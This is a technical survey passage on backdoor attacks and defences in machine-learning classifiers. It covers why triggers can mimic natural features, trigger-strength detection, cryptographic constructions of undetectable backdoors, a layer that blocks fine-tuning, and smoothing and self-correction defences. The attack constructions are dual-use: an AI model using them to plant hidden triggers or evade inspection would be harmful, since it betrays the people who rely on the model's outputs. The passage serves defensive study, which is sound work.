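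In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain why the method loses accuracy. It assumes that features found in many training images are enough for good predictions, but real datasets also contain useful features that appear in only a few. A network trained on a small part of the data may have no examples of them to learn from. A defence that ignores anything rare enough to be a backdoor will also ignore these features.

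### Why a backdoor can pass for a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues turn this overlap into a general argument that no defender can identify a backdoor from the training data without making assumptions:

1. A trigger is a feature like any other. One can describe both as a function that returns 1 for images containing a certain pattern and 0 for the rest.
2. Natural features can work as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a network trained on unaltered data label it "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers makes the label "deer" more likely.
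3. An attacker can plant a feature that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network towards "cat".
4. There is almost no formal description of how natural images are distributed, so a defender cannot calculate which features ought to be in the data.
5. The same training set could therefore come from an attacker or from nature, and any rule that looks only at the data must give the same verdict in both cases.

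The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is weaker for some triggers than for others. In natural images, energy falls steadily from low to high frequencies. This is only a partial description of such images, but it makes FTrojan's identical shift at the highest frequency hard to explain as a natural feature, although a detector still has to find the shift. The argument applies much better to 3S, which moves coefficients towards values taken from real images of the target class.

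Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues look for one that an attacker cannot easily violate without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a network's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when $k$ images with that feature were in its training set. The output here is the score for the image's given label minus the highest other score. The feature's strength is

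$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

which is the effect of one more example. If the dataset contains $p$ triggered images and each network trains on a random share $\alpha$ of the data, the assumption is that the trigger's strength at $k=\alpha p$ exceeds that of every other feature with $p$ examples by some margin.

Their justification is that the trigger does nothing without poisoned images and works well with all of them, so $g_\phi$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. This does not show that it rises steeply at $\alpha p$, or more steeply than for other features. In one of their eight experiments, with a poisoning rate of 5%, half of the poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem.

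A whole-image trigger that networks learn from very few examples could cause the same failure at much lower poisoning rates. A defender would then have to try several values of $\alpha$ without knowing which is right.

To estimate the strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks per experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and used them to estimate how much each training image affects the output for every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another and removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups (20% in the experiment that had failed). They prove that an exact search finds the poisoned images if the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough. But the exact search is too slow to run, so the experiments used an approximate search, which the proof does not cover.

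After removal and retraining, accuracy on triggered images was between 83.1% and 85.1% in all eight experiments, compared with 10.7% to 75.6% before. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, ISPL, was more accurate on triggered images in six experiments but reached only 71.3% in its worst case, a clean-label attack. ISPL assumes that poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones, which can be false when the poisoned images are correctly labeled. The definition of strength does not refer to a trigger's shape, but the experiments tested only a single black pixel, a 3 × 3 black square and a three-part pattern, not triggers spread across the whole image.

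### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases the weights of a finished model reveal no more about a backdoor than the data does. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Black-box undetectability applies to users who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and white-box undetectability applies to users who can also read the weights.

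Their black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the classifier if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof relies on the basic cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

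Such a trigger could be extremely faint. Suppose the attacker stores a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of 512 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. About half of those values would change by one grey level each, giving a PSNR of about 59 decibels. The pattern would look like random noise and differ from image to image, so one triggered image would not help anyone make another. Most lossy compression would erase it. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make a signature withstand disturbances much smaller than the trigger.

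They also show how to protect a backdoor from fine-tuning. An attacker can add one layer to any network so that it computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then changes nothing. This would be easy to notice in practice, because a normal network's weights change during fine-tuning.

The white-box results cover much simpler networks. One is the random Fourier features model,

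$$h(x)=\text{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the $g_i$ and $b_i$ stay at their random starting values. (Despite the name, these features are not the image's frequency coefficients.) The attacker draws the random values from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding the secret pattern to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the label. Detecting the altered distribution would be as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, on which much of post-quantum cryptography relies.

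This trigger is one fixed pattern added to every input, like FTrojan's. So no efficient trigger reconstruction method can reliably find even a fixed additive trigger in this type of network unless it also solves the lattice problem. A second white-box construction covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

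### How far the proofs reach image classifiers

The black-box theorem applies to a modern image classifier, but it does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a user who inspects the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the signature checker in their main construction. They show that a network of about four layers can check some signatures, so a checker might go unnoticed in a large model, but they do not prove that it would.

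The white-box theorems do not cover networks such as ResNet-18, where training changes the weights in every layer, and they leave open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent. They also assume that the attacker supplies the model, or at least the random numbers used to train it. Someone who can only poison the data has less control, and the paper that proves the theorems argues that the success of Spectral Signatures suggests such attacks are probably detectable. The theorems therefore do not show that FTrojan or the smooth trigger is undetectable, but they do rule out a test that works for every classifier from an untrusted supplier.

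Cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would not be enough either, because the random Fourier features attack uses exactly that program and data. The user would also need proof that the random numbers were genuine.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may stop working if the defender alters every input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse smoothing at test time, in which the defender averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each image. This needs no retraining, and the relevant norm is the trigger's norm in one image rather than in the whole training set.

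The formula used for RAB also applies when the noise is added to the input instead of the training data. For FTrojan's norm of 0.50 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or 64 grey levels, the winning label must get at least 97.7% of the votes. The smoothed classifier is then certain to give the image the same label with or without the trigger, whatever the trigger's frequencies. The white corner square would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 for the same guarantee at the same vote share. Fainter triggers are therefore easier to guard against here, although ordinary classifiers are rarely that consistent under noise of even 64 grey levels. The diffusion purifiers in the previous section also add noise, but without a certified vote they don't provide this guarantee.

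The defender must know how large the trigger can be, because, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn, an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that a malicious developer can make the model wrong for every input near a chosen image. All the noisy copies then get the wrong label, while average accuracy hardly changes. Because the vote is still consistent, the method certifies the wrong answer.

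One solution is to query the model on inputs that look like random draws from the data, where it is usually right. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 10 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. We can compute 3 + 4 by picking a random number, such as 5, and asking the program for 3 + 5 = 8 and 4 − 5 = 9, then for 8 + 9 = 7. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the right result.

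Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do something similar for models that predict a number, when the true values are close to a linear function. They choose two random points on a straight line with the input, query the model at both, and extrapolate back to the input. If the model returns 5 at distance 2 from the input and 7 at distance 3, the extrapolated value at the input is 1. Taking the median over many pairs removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The method needs no clean examples.

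However, extrapolation magnifies errors. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, half of all points lie within 0.023% of the radius from the surface. The two random points are therefore almost equally far from the centre, and a small error at either one greatly changes the extrapolated value. In the basic theorem, the model's usual error must be $20n$ times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where $n$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is 61,440. A second theorem reduces the amplification if random noise in the true values is harmless, and a third extends the method to polynomials.

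Another method produces an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. It applies when the inputs consist of +1s and −1s, with all combinations equally likely, and the correct labels are close to a function with a few large Fourier coefficients, such as a decision tree of limited depth. These coefficients correspond to products of inputs rather than waves in an image. The defender queries the suspect model to find which coefficients are large, then estimates their values from clean examples. An accurate model must have the same large coefficients, so the result does not depend on the attacker's choices.

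All these methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which a defender can check with a modest number of clean examples. They also require the true labels and the inputs to follow a known mathematical form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that secure removal is impossible without some assumption about the data. The theorems behind these methods require no assumption about the trigger, but photographs do not satisfy their conditions on the data. The label "cat" is not close to a linear function of the pixels, and photographs are far from uniformly distributed over all possible images. To use the approach for image classification, a defender would need a rule that derives a photograph's label from the labels of other, randomly chosen photographs.
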